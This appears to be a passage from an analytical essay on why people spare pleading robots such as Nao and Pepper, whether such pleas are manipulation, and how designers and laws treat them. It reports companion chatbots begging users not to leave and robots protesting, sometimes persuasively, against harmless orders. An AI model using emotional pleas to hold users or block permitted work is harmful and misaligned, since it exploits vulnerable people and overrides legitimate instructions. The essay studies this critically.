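Politeness explains small concessions well. It fits the users who said goodbye to the chatbot Jessie a second time, and perhaps the people who let the iCat finish its sentence. It may also explain some of the six people who left Nao on because they didn't want to act against its will, since it's polite to respect a stated wish. It doesn't easily explain why more of the people who left Nao on mentioned its fear, or why people would accept a longer boring task for the sake of a robot that whimpered but never asked for anything.

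Curiosity is a better explanation for why people wait than for why they spare the robot. Someone who wonders what Nao will say next has a reason to pause, but they could also press the button to find out. In Glasgow, seven people agreed to hit Pepper partly out of curiosity. The experimenter had described the robot as "shatterproof", meaning that it would break safely, and these participants wanted to test this.

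In the same interviews, 25 of the 65 people worried about the cost of damaging Pepper, and three of them weren't sure whether they would have to pay. Thirty disliked destroying property in general, and one said that smashing a toaster would bother them too. These worries could make anyone hesitate to hit a robot, which is another reason not to treat hesitation as a measure of sympathy.

But almost everyone switched off the silent Nao, so caution could explain why people spared the pleading one only if they heard the plea as a warning. Some may have, because Nao said it was scared that "it will not brighten up again", which a nervous student could take as a hint that it might not restart. The Debrecen students who told the experimenter they didn't know what to do may have had a similar worry, because in reply he assured them that switching Nao off was safe.

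### Pleasing the experimenter

The best-supported explanation of why people don't yield is that they want to be good participants. In Glasgow, 37 people said they hadn't wanted to hit Pepper but had agreed because they thought the experiment required it. One said they would have refused if the experimenter had asked the same thing at home, with her own robot. Four suspected that the experiment was testing their morality, and three thought of Milgram.

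This makes the Nao result harder to dismiss. Many of Horstmann's students took the offer to switch Nao off as a request, so complying meant pressing the button, yet 13 of the 43 who heard the plea left it on. Some may have guessed that the researchers wanted them to be kind. Of all 14 students who left Nao on, only two mentioned a fear of doing something wrong, though people don't always notice or admit such motives.

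An automatic social response therefore best explains the discomfort, which people can feel without believing that the machine has feelings. Whether they act on that discomfort seems to depend on what else they have reason to do. Pity was the most common reason people gave for leaving Nao on, but only eight of the 43 who heard the plea (19 percent) both left it on and said they felt sorry for it. The others who left it on had different reasons or didn't mention pity, which affects whether Nao's plea manipulated them.

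### Does the plea bypass reason?

Nao had no aims of its own. Horstmann's team wrote its lines, and an operator in the next room triggered them. If the plea was manipulation, the people who scripted and used it were the manipulators. It is harder to identify a manipulator when a chatbot composes its own pleas, because it's possible that nobody intended any particular sentence. Even then, a company that knows about the pleas chooses whether to leave them in.

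One common view is that manipulation bypasses reason. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity to reflect and deliberate. An emotional appeal can pass this test. If a friend cries and asks you not to leave, you learn something about how much your staying matters to them, and you can weigh that against your reasons for going.

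A robot's fear of the dark is a harder case, because whether the appeal is manipulation depends on what the listener believes. Datteri distinguishes several positions people can take on a robot's mind. *Eliminativists* think the robot has no mental states, *fictionalists* treat its mental states as part of a story, and *agnostics* have no view either way.

An eliminativist may be certain that Nao feels nothing and still leave it on. If the sound of begging overwhelms her, the plea has clearly bypassed her reason, because she is acting on a feeling that she herself thinks has no basis. But she might have a reason that doesn't depend on Nao's feelings. She may not want to become someone who ignores pleas for mercy, or she may enjoy playing along, as a fictionalist would. She is then using her reason, and there is little cause to call the plea manipulative under Sunstein's definition.

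An agnostic can reason her way to the same choice. Let *p* be the probability, in her view, that Nao can suffer, *h* how bad switching it off would be if it can, and *c* the cost of leaving it on. She should leave it on if

p × h > c

In Horstmann's experiment, participants lost almost nothing by leaving the robot on, so even a tiny chance that it could be harmed would be enough reason to do so. This is ordinary caution, like slowing down for a shape in the road that is probably a plastic bag.

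The problem is where her *p* comes from. A plea is evidence of feeling only if a robot that feels is more likely to make it than a robot that doesn't:

odds that it feels, after the plea = odds before × P(plea if it feels) / P(plea if it doesn't)

An operator played Nao's plea to everyone in two of the four groups. They would have heard it whether or not Nao felt anything, so the plea was no evidence that Nao had feelings. But a participant who heard it didn't know about the operator. If the plea made her think Nao was more likely to have feelings, she reasoned sensibly from a false impression that the researchers had given her.

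Other people had no reason to refuse. Three of the 14 who left Nao on wrote that they had a free choice. If a stranger asks you to leave a light on and you don't need it off, you can agree without being manipulated. The request may change what you do, but you would agree to almost any harmless request.

A change in behavior therefore doesn't prove that a plea bypassed anyone's reason. The 28-point difference in the Nao experiment probably comes from people of all these kinds, and nobody knows in what proportions. To find out, researchers would have to ask people what they believed about the robot before they decided, and whether they still endorsed their decision once they knew the fear was scripted.

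### False impressions and exploited weaknesses

The agnostic's case suggests that deliberation doesn't protect people much from manipulation. Someone who studies a company's forged accounts for a week before buying it has deliberated carefully, but the forger has still manipulated them.

Some philosophers locate the fault in what the manipulator intends. On Robert Noggle's account, a manipulator tries to give someone a belief, desire or emotion that the manipulator regards as mistaken or inappropriate. A designer who knows that a robot feels nothing, but has it beg so that people will pity it as if it did, fits this description. On this account, the plea is manipulative even if the listener thinks it over before pressing the button.

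Others object that the appeal exploits a weakness, which doesn't require a false belief. A lonely man may know that his companion chatbot is software and that its maker profits when he stays, and still find "Please don't leave, I need you!" almost impossible to refuse. Telling him that it is software wouldn't help, because he already knows.

These accounts identify cases of manipulation that the bypassing view misses, but they can also include cases that aren't manipulation. An actor tries to make an audience grieve for someone who doesn't exist, and people don't call that manipulation, presumably because the audience has agreed to it and can leave. The students in Horstmann's study had agreed to an experiment but not to this pretense, although the researchers explained it to them afterward.

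A robot's fake emotion can also convey accurate information about the situation. Moshkina's robot guide acted frightened to get people out of a supposedly unsafe building. If the danger had been real, people would have been right to hurry to the exit, even though the robot's fear was fake. On Noggle's account, the display seems not to be manipulative in that case, because alarm is the appropriate response to real danger. The same display would be manipulative if the designer wanted people to stay behind and comfort the robot.

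### Should designers use distress?

Matthias Scheutz has warned since at least 2012 about *unidirectional emotional bonds*, in which a person becomes attached to a robot that can't feel anything in return. He and Briggs argue that the time, energy and attention people spend on such a robot could have gone to someone able to suffer. They note that people grow attached even to Roombas, and that lonely people are more inclined to see human qualities in objects. They fear a vicious cycle in which lonely people turn to machines and withdraw further from others.

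They also worry that people might give a robot's apparent interests too much weight against the real interests of a person or an animal. Some philosophers doubt that anyone would choose a robot over a human life, and Briggs and Scheutz see the danger as one for the future, when machines are more convincing. A more immediate harm is that a distress display can upset the person who sees it, even if it has no other effect.

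The experiments only partly support these warnings. They show that people respond to distress that isn't real, but almost all involve one short meeting, so they can't show that anyone neglected other people as a result. Bartneck's blunter answer to misplaced sympathy is to ignore the display. "The robots of today do not care," he wrote, as quoted by Popular Science.

Wieringa worries that companies will use emotional appeals to make money. She gave Radboud University the example of a new Tamagotchi, the virtual pet of the 1990s, that owners have to pay to feed. She wants governments to decide when robots and chatbots may express emotions. The goodbye experiments suggest that crude begging is a poor business strategy, but the people in them hardly knew Jessie. A child who has raised a virtual pet for a year is a much better target, and would be paying to end distress that the company had created.

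Wieringa nevertheless opposes a complete ban, partly because therapeutic robots that express emotions might help people work through difficult experiences. Others defend distress displays, or at least robots that object, for several reasons.

One reason for a robot to object is to protect equipment. Briggs and colleagues give the example of someone ordering a robot to walk off a cliff. An objection alerts the person if the order is a mistake, and a refusal protects the robot's owner if the order is malicious. This is a good argument for objecting but a weak one for sounding afraid, because "There is a cliff ahead, and the fall would destroy this robot" gives the person everything they need to know.

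Stopping cruelty is a better reason to use distress in particular, and most of Wieringa's participants accepted it. It rests on an old argument, which Kant made about animals, that cruelty to one kind of creature hardens people toward others. Wieringa and colleagues note that there is little evidence so far that cruelty to robots hardens people toward living beings. Showing distress could also backfire by giving a bully the reaction they want.

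The third defense concerns wrongful orders. Briggs and Scheutz point out that a robot that shuts down or refuses obstructs someone without necessarily changing their mind, whereas a protest makes going ahead socially uncomfortable. They concede that this won't stop someone determined to do wrong. It is also unclear who should decide what is wrong. In the tower experiments, a robot with no moral judgment protested against a harmless order, and many students gave in. A robot that misunderstood a situation could be just as persuasive in preventing something that ought to happen.

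A robot can also object on moral grounds without pretending to suffer. Briggs and colleagues showed 58 people videos in which someone playing the board game Battleship asked the robot Pepper either for a hint or to check another player's wallet for money. Pepper responded with a mild question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me...") or a rebuke. Viewers found the rebuke too harsh for the hint request, and there was weaker evidence that they found the question too mild for the wallet request. So people expect the strength of an objection to match the offense, and by that standard it would be hard to justify a robot sobbing over a tower of cans. However, the study measured viewers' opinions, not whether either response would have stopped anyone.

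Briggs and Scheutz propose comparing their sobbing robot with one that calmly states a principle, such as that it is unethical to destroy another agent's property. If the calm version worked as well, designers would have little justification for making the robot sob. If it didn't, they would face Briggs and Scheutz's question of whether the harm a display prevents outweighs the distress and false attachment it may cause. A display is easier to defend when it protects someone other than the company that sells the robot.

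### The law

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behavior in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A plea that keeps a user chatting for another half minute would probably not qualify, while one that drew a vulnerable person into serious debt might. China's internet regulator addressed companion services more directly in draft rules on humanlike AI published in December 2025. The draft barred providers from harming users' mental health through emotional manipulation, and required companion services to offer an easy exit and let users leave. In the United States, New York's companion-chatbot law took effect in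 November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require certain disclosures that the user is talking to a machine, and procedures for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. As enacted, neither specifically forbids a chatbot from begging its user to stay.
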